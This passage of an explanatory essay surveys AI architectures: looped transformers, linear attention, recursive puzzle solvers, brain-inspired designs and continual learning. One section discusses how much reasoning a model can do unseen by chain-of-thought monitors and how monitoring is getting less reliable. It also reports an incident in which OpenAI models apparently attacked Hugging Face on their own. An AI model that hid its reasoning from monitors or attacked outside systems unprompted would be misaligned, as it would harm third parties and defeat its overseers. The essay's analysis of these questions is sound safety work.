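If list length grew in proportion to depth, then based on Pachocki's statement, Astra could handle lists at most twice as long as GPT-4 could. On the original test, it handled lists seven times as long. So either most of the gain came from using each layer better, or the depth that matters here is greater than the depth Pachocki had in mind, as it would be with a shared cache.

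Training can make a model use its layers much better. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models went from failing most of Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic problems to solving nearly all of them immediately, and there are no reports that these models used loops. OpenAI's account of Astra also suggests that training explains the improvement. The company credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" and doesn't mention architecture, although it would hardly do so if it wanted to keep the design secret.

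According to the system card, Astra is much better than earlier models at following instructions about how its written reasoning should look, such as using only lowercase letters. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls this ability controllability and found that it rose during reinforcement learning, when one would expect a model's architecture to stay the same. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's higher controllability. It also found that controllability is correlated with the ability to answer without written reasoning. Training is therefore a plausible cause of both, but OpenAI's statement about architecture covers only controllability.

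Published research on loops also suggests a modest effect. At equal depth, distinct layers usually do at least as well as repeated ones, and Chen, Vegesna and colleagues measured reductions in computation well below a factor of two. These findings give no reason to expect an eightfold increase in score on ARC-AGI-3.

The best argument for the loops is that they might make a small increase in depth more useful than it appears. To answer "In which country was the author of this novel born?", a model first has to identify the author and then retrieve the author's birthplace. If an ordinary 60-layer model identifies the author at layer 40 but has stored the birthplace in layer 25, it has already passed the layer it needs. To answer such questions reliably, it has to store the birthplace again in a later layer. A looped model runs layer 25 again in the next round, when it can use the author it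 identified in the first round to retrieve the birthplace. Each extra round gives it another chance to use all the facts it has stored.

This fits Astra's perfect score on chains of ten lookups, its large gains on causal reasoning and its small gains on crosswords. But the lookup tasks might not depend on memorised facts, and better training could produce the same pattern.

Settling the matter would require comparing two models with the same data and training, one that loops through its layers and one that runs the same number of layers without repeating any. OpenAI has published no such comparison. On present evidence, loops may well explain part of what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. They are less likely to explain its results on tests where it can write as much as it needs. Its best ARC-AGI-3 score also depended on memory.

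### How deep a model can think before it writes

Whatever the loops contributed, they also matter for monitoring. Developers read their models' chains of thought to check for unintended behaviour, which works only as long as the important steps appear there. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah defined opaque serial depth as the longest chain of computing steps that a model can do without passing a result through something readable. Sheffield and colleagues use it as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model could do without writing it down.

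Their rule of thumb makes it possible to compare the additions from the earlier sections. For a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 4,096 tokens, it gives roughly these depths:

| Design | Steps between readable results |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with written reasoning of any length | 2,464 |
| The same with 4,096 filler tokens added | 2,496 |
| All layers run four times | 9,856 |
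| Ten continuous thoughts before the answer | About 27,000 |
| Loops that share a cache across tokens | Grows with every token |

A longer chain of thought does not increase the first figure, because each written token is readable. By this measure, running 32 layers twice is no worse than running 64 layers once. It may be a little better, since the intermediate results in Sesodia and colleagues' looped model were easier to follow.

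Loops are easier to add after training than layers are. To double the depth of an ordinary model, a company has to train a new one. Huginn could run for more loops than it averaged in training, so a company with such a model could add loops as soon as competitors gave it a reason to. But Ouro got worse beyond four loops, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the two Astra resembles.

Astra also shows the risk of relying on this measure alone. If Pachocki's figure covers the whole computation, Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, yet it can do far more than twice as much without writing out its reasoning. A limit on depth caps the number of steps, but models can differ in how much they achieve in the same number of steps.

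### The dispute over readable reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) described written reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Its many authors, including Pachocki, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. TNW (2026) points out that people on both sides of the argument about Astra had signed it.

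The first reactions to The Information's report were severe. Ryan Greenblatt, who ran the early tests of fillers on frontier models, said that if true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network explained his concern to Kahn by citing an incident in July 2026, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

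Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about the precedent. If one leading company gains from using loops, others may copy it and go further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical limits.

Pachocki replied that the depth is still modest, so Astra has to write down its reasoning on hard problems, as earlier models did. He agreed that monitoring is becoming less reliable, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

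OpenAI's tests support the second part, at least in that monitoring has become less reliable. A second model, given only the chain of thought, was substantially worse at telling what Astra had done than what GPT-5.6 Sol had done. Most of the drop came from shorter and less informative reasoning, and much of it disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. A monitor that was given only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and concludes that developers need ways of checking models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

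Reasoning can also get shorter because a better model makes fewer mistakes and has less to correct. Small models have always needed more tokens than large ones for the same problem. Users see little difference, because OpenAI has hidden most of the raw reasoning since its first reasoning model. *An alien mind*, an essay from OpenAI, says the company did this partly to protect the reasoning from pressure to make it look good. Developers and outside evaluators who can read the reasoning lose about as much whether a loop replaced a step or the model no longer needed to write it down. The essay also says that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring the reasoning is "progressively diminishing".

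If the decline doesn't depend on architecture, as Pachocki says, a ban on loops would not stop it, though it would remove one way of making it worse. Sheffield and colleagues make the less drastic proposal that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. For Astra, that would mean publishing the number of layer runs per token and whether later tokens can read the results of the last loop. Neither disclosure would reveal much about how to train a competing model, and together they would settle most of what is still unclear about Pachocki's factor of two.

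## Replacing the transformer: the rival designs

Loops, thought tokens and beacons keep the transformer's basic operations and change how a model uses them. Some researchers would rather replace attention, copy more of the brain, or stop training models to predict the next token. Of these rival designs, only linear attention is now used in large language models, usually alongside ordinary attention.

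### Linear attention: a memory of fixed size

A transformer has to keep the key and value of every earlier token, because the softmax weighs each new query against all the keys. If a layer leaves out the softmax, it can rearrange the sum over earlier tokens i:

Σ_i (k_i · q) v_i = Sᵀ q, where S = Σ_i k_i v_iᵀ

S is a table of numbers whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. For each new token, the layer adds k vᵀ to S and can then throw k and v away.

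Plain addition goes wrong when a text corrects itself. Suppose it gives a door code as 4 and later changes it to 7. If both statements produce the same key, S returns 11. Gated DeltaNet, the version in Alibaba's Qwen models, avoids this by first checking what the memory already holds. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), by the Qwen team, gives the update, which in simplified notation is:

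faded = α S

error = v − fadedᵀ k

new S = faded + β k errorᵀ

The layer computes α and β, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. α sets how much of the old memory to keep, and β sets how much of the error to write. With α at 0.9 and β close to 1, the stored 4 fades to 3.6, the error is 3.4, and the memory returns about 7.

State-space layers, such as those of the Mamba models, belong to the same family. They also fade a fixed-size state and add the new input to it:

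h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

Mamba has no step that looks up and subtracts the old value, so it can't replace one fact as precisely.

All these updates are linear in the old state, so software can combine them in groups, as it can the cup shuffles, and train on all positions in parallel. An LSTM doesn't allow this. However, linearity also keeps the chain of dependent steps short, so linear attention brings back the compact memory of recurrent networks but little of their serial depth.

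### What a fixed memory forgets

In Qwen3.5, S has 128 × 128, or 16,384, numbers, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). Each head (one of the parallel attention computations in a layer) has its own S. An ordinary head with keys and values of 128 numbers each stores 256 numbers per token, so S takes up as much room as 64 tokens do in an ordinary head, however long the text is.

Facts in S can fade or be disturbed by other facts. If α averages 0.99, a fact keeps 37 percent of its strength after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000. Holding α closer to 1 avoids this, but then S fills up. Keys of 128 numbers allow only 128 directions at right angles to one another, so once S holds more than 128 facts, writing one disturbs others. Like a beacon, the layer also has to select what to keep before the question is available.

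Qwen3.5 therefore keeps ordinary attention in one layer out of four. *TinyCeNN-LM* (2026) reports that the smallest version has 6 such layers out of 24. These layers can look up any earlier token exactly, while the others carry a running summary. The KV cache shrinks to about a quarter of its usual size but still grows with the text. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes a newer hybrid that pairs the recurrent layers with attention to recent tokens only. Its cache stops growing, but the model can't look up a token exactly once it falls outside that recent span.

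The Qwen team tested its mixture by training three models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, on the same 480 billion tokens. One used full attention in every layer. The other two used it in every fourth layer and filled the rest either with attention to the last 128 tokens or with Gated DeltaNet. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid with short windows | Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet |
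|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.7 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| MATH | 49.4 | 45.5 | 54.0 |
| GSM8K | 75.1 | 74.2 | 77.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 63.8 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| EvalPlus (code) | 51.0 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| MultiPL-E (code) | 39.7 | 41.9 | 47.5 |
| Average of all nine tests | 49.9 | 51.2 | 53.8 |

This is the best evidence for any rival design, because the models are large and matched in size and training text. Gated DeltaNet beat full attention on eight of the nine tests. But the hybrid with short windows also beat full attention on average, even though it has access to less of the text, so some of the gain may come from having fewer full-attention layers. None of the nine tests measures exact recall from a long document, which is the design's weak point.

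The advantage might not grow with scale. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) compared DeltaNet with softmax attention in small models. DeltaNet was better by 2.8 points of perplexity at a width of 128 and by 1.1 at 512, but softmax attention was better by 0.1 at 1,024. The Qwen result shows that a hybrid can still gain at a much larger size, but it covers only one size, so it can't show a trend.

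Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that came out of this work, has 125 billion parameters. It beat its 397-billion-parameter predecessor on eight of fourteen tests with about a ninth of the training computation. This is weak evidence about linear attention, because the predecessor was already a hybrid and the team changed several other things. Late in training, the team replaced the remaining full-attention layers with sparse attention like DeepSeek's, so they evidently still thought exact lookup was worth keeping.

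### Small networks that revise their answers

A different group of rivals became famous for solving puzzles with very few parameters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a network (HRM) with 27 million parameters and two parts, loosely modelled on fast and slow processes in the brain. The fast part updates its state several times while the slow part's state stays fixed. Then the slow part updates once:

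z_fast ← F(z_fast + z_slow + question), repeated

z_slow ← G(z_slow + z_fast), once

With the published settings, the fast part runs twice before each update of the slow part, and this cycle runs twice. An outer loop then feeds the result back in for up to 16 rounds. Each part is a four-layer transformer, so the model runs up to (2 + 1) × 2 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers in sequence. HRM therefore resembles the looped language models, but it works on the whole answer at once instead of writing one token at a time.

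Its best-known result is on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3 percent, compared with 34.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini. Wang and colleagues wrote of a "transformative advancement toward universal computation".

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) then introduced a simpler design that outperformed HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). Its single two-layer network keeps a current answer y and a scratch state z. The network revises z six times using the question and y, then uses z to revise y. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, with only 1,000 training examples, TRM reached 87.4 percent accuracy, compared with 55.0 percent for HRM. Doubling the number of layers lowered TRM's accuracy to 79.5 percent. Smaller changes also lowered it, such as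 using two separate networks (82.4 percent).

The version that reached 87.4 percent on Sudoku mixes the 81 squares with a fixed set of learned weights instead of attention. It solved none of the 30 × 30 mazes, while the version with attention solved 85.3 percent of them.

Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, retrained the main designs on the same data and added their own, with these results in percent:

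| Model | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without recursion | – | 18.3 | 8.0 | 33.5 | 1.7 |
| HRM | 27 million | 50.0 | 71.1 | 40.3 | 4.2 |
| TRM | 7 million | 87.4 | 80.0 | 44.6 | 2.5 |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model | 13.6 million | 98.4 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 11.7 |

Recursion clearly helps with Sudoku and mazes. On ARC-AGI-1, the transformer without recursion scores close to HRM, and none of these models does well on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

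### Where the puzzle scores come from

ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. It then examined how HRM's components contributed to its performance. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters, trained in the same way, came within about 5 points of HRM without any tuning and with less computation.

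The outer loop mattered much more than the two-speed design. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and eight rounds doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but limited to one when answering still scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with only one. Staged training similarly explained most of Coconut's gain on ProsQA.

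HRM also receives only the new grid and an identification number when it answers, not the puzzle's example pairs. It learned what to do for each number by training on the example pairs of the test puzzles themselves, though not on the answers to the test grids. When ARC Prize trained HRM on those puzzles alone, without the 560 others in the original mixture, it still scored 31 percent, down from 41.

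Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found the same dependence in TRM. With the wrong identification number, its score fell from 40 percent to zero. Voting over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with colours swapped or grids rotated, accounted for almost 11 of the 40 points. The first recursion step alone reached 38.3 percent, so the later steps added little.

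This makes the comparison with o3-mini uneven, because HRM has trained on each puzzle's examples and the language model hasn't. The results still have some value, since learning a rule from two or three examples is hard, even with thousands of altered copies, and 7 million parameters is very few. But the method is closer to training a small specialized model for each set of puzzles than to building a general reasoner.

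Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that recursion helps because larger networks overfit when data is scarce, but admits to having no theory for this. The looped language models described earlier also gained most when they were trained on the same small text many times. If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink as training data grows, making these designs less promising as a replacement for large language models. The largest test so far is HRM-Text, a language model with 1 billion parameters.

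### Pathway's BDH

The company Pathway goes further in imitating the brain. Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), in *The Dragon Hatchling*, describe BDH, a language model made of "neurons" that strengthen their connections when they are active together. Neuroscientists call this Hebbian learning. In the version for ordinary AI chips, each layer stores the connections in a table:

ρ_t = (ρ_(t−1) + v_t x_tᵀ) U

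Here x_t holds the activity of all the neurons, v_t is a short summary of the layer's input, and U fades or rotates the older entries. This is also linear attention, but it lacks Gated DeltaNet's correction step and has a far larger memory. A model with 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons and summaries of 256 numbers, so the table in each layer has 8.4 million entries. Only about 5 percent of the neurons are active for any one token, which makes it easier to see what each neuron responds to.

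Kosowski and colleagues compared BDH with GPT-2-style transformers, a 2019 design, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. On translation, a version of BDH with extra gates matched the transformer at every size. The models had the same number of parameters and the same training data, but BDH used more computation. All its layers share one set of weights, so a ten-layer model uses each weight about ten times per token, compared with once in a GPT-2 model. Software that skips inactive neurons could reduce some of this difference.

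The paper also concludes that Hebbian learning, combined with neural circuits, is enough for reasoning "at the scale of the brain". A translation model that performs about as well as GPT-2 is very weak evidence for a claim about the brain.

In August 2026 Pathway presented a successor for ARC puzzles, described in Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues' *BDH-CQ* (2026). Unlike HRM and TRM, the model reads a puzzle's examples when it answers. The examples change its memory but not its weights, and the model then revises a hidden state several times before producing the grid. With 150 million parameters, it scored 29.5 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. TRM scored higher, but BDH-CQ needs no training on the puzzles it has to solve, which makes its score a better test of reasoning.

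Pathway puts BDH-CQ's cost at $0.0007 per puzzle, and Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* repeated the claim that this is up to 11 times cheaper than a leading OpenAI model. That model is GPT-5.6 Luna at its low setting, which scored 34.2 percent. Elsewhere in Pathway's paper, a run with the same score of 29.5 percent costs $0.0027 per puzzle, which would make BDH-CQ about three times cheaper than Luna. Pathway also counts only chip rental, while OpenAI's price has to cover its other expenses too, and Luna can do many things besides grid puzzles.

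The detailed tests show where BDH-CQ fails. It learned new colour codes, getting all 96 outputs right. It sorted up to five bars by length almost without error, but got only 1 of 24 outputs right with eight bars. When it had to swap two colours and also move the pattern, it failed all 72 times.

Engdahl and colleagues write that early experiments confirm transformer-like scaling from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters. They give no data, and the exact update rules are secret, so outsiders can't check the claim. An audit reproduced the ARC-AGI-1 score, but the auditors are among the paper's authors and had no access to the weights. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, described transformers as "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time" in an interview for *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026). BDH's table of connections, which changes with every token, is an interesting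 answer to that criticism, but the published tests cover short texts and small grids much better than long stretches of time.

### The Continuous Thought Machine

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company whose technology chief Llion Jones helped invent the transformer, changes the artificial neuron itself. In a transformer, a neuron turns its current input into one number. In Sakana's Continuous Thought Machine, each neuron has a small network of its own that looks at its recent inputs, and the whole model runs for many internal steps on the same problem. The model reads its results from the timing of the neurons. For neurons i and j, with activities z_i and z_j at each step, it computes roughly:

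S_ij = Σ_t z_i(t) z_j(t)

If two neurons tend to be active at the same steps, the sum is large. A model with 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 pairs of neurons, so it has about 500,000 of these sums to work with.

Sakana tested the design on tasks such as mazes and image recognition. It correctly classified about 72 percent of images from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. The best vision models score much higher, though Sakana was not aiming for a record. The tests show that a network can learn to compute with timing. That this will help with language or general reasoning is still only a hope, since no one has published a large-scale comparison with a transformer on either.

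### Predicting meaning instead of words or pixels

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, objects mainly to what models learn to predict. If a glass falls off a table, a model that predicts the video has to guess the position of every splinter. LeCun proposed in 2022 that a model should predict an abstract description of what comes next, in which "the glass is broken" might be enough. He calls this the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It hides part of an image or video and minimises:

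error = ‖ predictor(encoder(visible part)) − encoder′(hidden part) ‖

The encoder turns its input into a vector, and encoder′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The encoder could make prediction perfect by giving every input the same vector, but the vectors would then carry no information about the input. The slow copy helps prevent this because it produces the target, which the encoder can't change directly.

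Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, has about 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements, such as picking up an object, in laboratories that were not in its training data. The result is promising for robotics, but the encoder and the predictor are both transformers, so it is not evidence against the transformer. If LeCun is right, AI needs a different training goal, which existing building blocks could serve.

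### Searching for programs

The most radical alternative uses no neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program that solves ARC puzzles by writing small programs that a person can read step by step. It keeps a population of candidate programs, changes them at random, and selects for those that explain the examples with the fewest errors and the shortest code. Built-in detectors for patterns such as movement, counting and sameness suggest where to start.

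AlexNot scored 13.33 percent on the public set of ARC-AGI-2, slightly above the best of the small recursive networks, which scored 11.7 percent. Each puzzle takes it 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costs $0.000035. GPT-6 Astra scored 55 percent on ARC-AGI-2 without written reasoning, but it is a much larger system.

Case and Danger say they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They combined AlexNot with the neural system that won the 2025 ARC contest, and the combination scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard, better than either system alone. This fits the view that the two approaches fail on different puzzles.

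The difficulty is extending AlexNot beyond such puzzles. Their designers limited the rules to a few basic ideas, and AlexNot has detectors for those ideas. A second version recovers equations from measurements, so the method isn't confined to grids. But somebody still has to choose the pieces from which it builds programs, and nobody knows how to do that for ordinary language.

### How far present scores can settle it

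The rivals have had very different tests against transformers:

| Design | Largest size | Fairest comparison with a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid | 397 billion parameters | Same size and training text: ahead on 8 of 9 tests |
| HRM and its successors | 1 billion | Same size, more computation: about 5 points ahead on ARC-AGI-1 |
| BDH | 1 billion | Same size and data, more computation: about level |
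| Continuous Thought Machine | Small research models | None on language |
| JEPA | About 1 billion | Doesn't apply, since it uses transformers |
| AlexNot | No trained network | None at equal cost |

Only the hybrids have been tested against the transformer at close to equal computation and used in models near the frontier. Some closed models may also be hybrids.

Sakana AI (2026) argues that a new approach may have to look worse before it looks better. Neural networks lagged behind other methods for decades, until the mid-2010s. That is a fair reason to keep funding unusual research, but the same argument could be made for every idea that never worked. Attention is a counterexample because it improved translation from the start, and the transformer beat the best translation systems in its first paper, with less training.

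A small budget explains why a rival can't match GPT-6 Astra, but not why it would lose to a transformer of the same size trained with the same computation, because researchers can afford that comparison at small sizes. Even there, the transformer benefits from years of tuning, so first results for a new design can fall far below what it can achieve. Shakhvalieva and colleagues got much of their improvement over HRM and TRM from better training. In one arithmetic test, changing only which steps of the loop received the error signal raised accuracy on unfamiliar problems from 17.9 to 71.2 percent. The Qwen team made Gated DeltaNet's forward pass two to three times faster just by rewriting its software.

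The trend with size is harder to explain by a lack of money. Gundlach and colleagues could already see the transformer's lead over the LSTM growing in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. BDH's published curve extends to models more than thirty times that size and stays roughly level with GPT-2's.

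## Learning after deployment: the limit that extra tokens do not remove

Most of the additions so far change what a model can do between reading a question and answering it. Some of the rival designs go a little further, since the tables inside Gated DeltaNet and BDH change with every token, but both start afresh with the next conversation. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, and its absence is probably the most common reason people give for thinking that AGI needs something new. The argument runs like this:

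1. People become good at a job mostly through practice, which changes them for good.
2. A deployed model has the same weights after its thousandth task as before its first.
3. Thought tokens add computation and beacons add memory, but neither changes the weights.
4. A model that improves on the job therefore needs something these additions don't supply.

The conclusion follows only if lasting improvement has to be in the weights. Software can save what a model writes and show it to the model again, and companies replace their models with retrained ones every few months. So the disagreement is over whether notes, long contexts and retraining can improve a model the way practice improves a person.

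### Patel and Sutton

Patel (2025), who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, compares the way people teach language models to a saxophone lesson in which each student makes one attempt and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never held a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play the piece. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes were.

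He had tried using models to edit his podcast. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first suggestions were bad, but they became good after he had rewritten a few paragraphs. The model lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with him because the session summary had left out the reason for it.

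A year later, Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* explained why more training before release might not help. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a model can repeat thousands of times from the same starting point. A company can make a thousand copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through the same checkout, and nobody can rerun an election or a court case. Many lessons come up only once, during deployment, and a model that needs thousands of attempts can't learn from them. Patel concludes that the weights have to change, but he doubts that architecture is the obstacle and suspects that models lack a good training objective.

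Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks language models are the wrong place to start. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that they learn what a person would say in a situation, when they should learn what will happen if they act. In his view, they have no goal in the outside world, so there is no standard for judging whether what they did was right, and an unexpected reply from a user doesn't change them. Patel sums up Sutton's position as a call for a new architecture that learns all the time and needs no separate training phase.

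Patel objected that a reasoning model can notice halfway through a problem that its approach is wrong and start again, and that reinforcement learning on mathematics does give it a goal. Sutton answered that mathematics is calculation, while the consequences of actions in the world have to be learned from the world.

Sutton's description fits pretraining better than it fits current agents. For example, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games by trying actions. But its weights stayed the same, so the part of his objection about lasting change still holds.

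His own remedy isn't obviously a new building block, either. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company he has since co-founded, he calls networks' tendency to lose old knowledge "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used neurons so that the network can keep learning. This changes how a network is trained, and it works with ordinary layers.

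### Byrnes's stronger claim

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that training a model to imitate can't produce real continual learning. The main example in the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* is a network that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, improving over a million rounds. The question is whether a transformer trained on recordings of the whole process could then keep learning as the network does.

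Byrnes thinks a transformer cannot imitate a network that keeps learning. Such a network changes its weights repeatedly, and each change builds on the ones before. The transformer's weights are frozen after deployment, so it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations. He argues that the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out, which means running the learning algorithm rather than imitating it. He extends the claim to models trained with reinforcement learning.

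Byrnes also imagines training a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model would fail to solve hard problems that the textbooks don't cover, because each concept depends on others. An explanation of eigenvectors makes no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrix multiplication, and the model would have only one forward pass to make sense of it before writing the next token. A written chain of thought wouldn't help, in his view, since it only adds more text that the model has to understand from scratch in the next pass, whereas a human student's brain changes as she reads the same textbooks.

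One commenter replied that the KV cache can substitute for updated weights. The model could work out what a matrix is, write itself a suitable explanation, and later build on the stored keys and values. Reinforcement learning could reward explanations that prove useful. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could get such a model to understand eigenvectors within a single pass.

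Byrnes is too pessimistic about what carries over between passes. When the model reads chapter five, its twentieth layer can use what lower layers computed about chapter one without redoing that work, because the results are in the KV cache. But he is right that the bottom layers can't read a finished concept from the top layers except as words, so a long enough chain of concepts runs into the same limit as the digit sum.

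This makes the dispute partly about architecture. Another commenter asked what would change if the first layer could read the last layer's output from the previous token. Coconut opens this "down" path, and a looped model can open it by sharing its cache. The path would let a model build new concepts on earlier ones without putting each into words. But the weights that process those concepts would stay the same, and a sceptic could say that the model is still no better at using the concepts.

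Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer that writes enough steps can carry out any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Byrnes accepts this kind of point but considers it irrelevant, because a model could imitate a computer one step at a time without understanding what the computer was doing. The important question is whether a model can learn this way with a reasonable amount of computation. Theory doesn't settle that, and nobody has run the experiment with linear algebra.

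### Three years of work in one context

The main reply to all three is that a model with a long enough context does not need to change its weights. If new employees need six months to become useful, a model could keep six months of work in its context and read it before every decision.

Suppose someone reads and thinks about 40,000 tokens a day. In three years that comes to:

40,000 × 365 × 3 ≈ 44 million tokens

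Epoch AI estimates a higher rate. A person might read 30,000 tokens a day and think another 60,000, assuming six hours of thought at the speed of speech. That is roughly 100,000 tokens a day, or 35 million a year. Images use far more tokens. At two screenshots a second and 250 tokens per screenshot, a million tokens covers only about half an hour of computer work. Ten billion tokens would cover nearly eight months of nonstop recording, or almost three years of eight-hour working days.

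The memory needed depends heavily on the model's design. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Llama 3 70B stores 320 KB for each token in its context. For 44 million tokens, that is 14 TB, about as much fast memory as an Nvidia rack of 72 chips has. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token, so the same number of tokens would take 39 GB, half of what one H100 chip can hold. Memory is therefore no longer a serious obstacle to storing a text diary of three years at work, though DeepSeek's model can't use one that long because its context is limited to a million tokens.

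Context limits have hardly moved since Epoch AI wrote that they were growing thirtyfold a year, when Gemini 2.5 Pro could take a million tokens. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) described the race for longer contexts as having paused, with the three leading companies all at a million tokens. A million tokens is 25 days of experience at 40,000 tokens a day. Cost is one reason for the pause. Google had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take 10 million tokens, but didn't release it because it was expensive to run.

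Until contexts grow, a model has to choose what to keep. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could together work like learning on the job. Epoch AI suggests that a model could also use idle time to review recent work and look for connections, or that a trained KV cache could hold experience that is hard to put into words. Either would address the saxophone example, since the notes would no longer have to be ordinary text.

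Thousands of copies of a model work at the same time, and even a perfect long context would hold only one copy's experience. Changing the weights could combine what all the copies learn, which a human workforce can't do. Joining their contexts instead would make the text thousands of times longer.

### Finding a fact and learning a pattern

Models have become very good at finding things in a long context. In OpenAI's eight-needle test, a model must find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a text. *Long Context Benchmarks* gives scores for texts of nearly a million tokens: 24.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, 36.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved the test at this length and, as Simon Willison noted, scored 100 percent on texts half as long.

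Learning on the job requires noticing patterns as well as remembering facts. An employee who remembers every email but never notices that a certain client always pays late hasn't learned much. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on texts of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, with tasks that require learning a pattern from examples or keeping track of something that changes. Models with similar scores on recall tests differed widely on these tasks, and their scores fell as the texts got longer. Even the best models made mistakes in tracking changes.

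*LEAPS* also found that models often did worse on these tasks after the training that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoner. This is awkward for companies that expect reinforcement learning to solve the problem. The training has greatly improved reasoning, but it may have weakened the ability to learn from a long context. The evidence is mixed. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on up to a million tokens and found that reasoning models scored higher on average than others at every length. However, it compared different models, while *LEAPS* compared models with their own earlier versions.

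*ATLAS* also found that some models suddenly got much worse beyond 128,000 tokens. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well at 128,000 tokens on easy versions of the tasks, but their scores collapsed on harder ones. The paper tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, all older than Astra, so today's best models might do better.

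Training on longer texts doesn't automatically fix this. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that longer training texts first improved next-word prediction and then made it worse, and that accuracy on multiple-choice questions answered from memory followed the same pattern. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that models may get worse at long contexts when the company trains them on shorter ones. Together these suggest that developers can't get good performance at long contexts just by increasing the length.

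The closest test of learning on the job is *EdgeBench* (2026), in which agents work on a task for up to 12 hours. It gave one version of Claude Opus 4.8 a 200,000-token context and another a million-token context. Both could write files, keep notes and summarise earlier work. On 42 tasks, the version with the longer context scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

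So notes and summaries lose something that the original record preserves, as Patel had complained. If that loss increased with experience, the gap should have grown, but it shrank slightly. This mildly supports the view that notes are enough, although 12 hours is very short compared with the six months a new employee might need.

### Learning while reading

Some designs do change weights as the model works. Gated DeltaNet is one of them, if its table S counts as a set of weights. Suppose S should return the value v when it gets the key k. Its error is:

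loss = ½ ‖v − Sᵀk‖²

The standard way to train a network is to move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Doing this once, with a step of size β, gives:

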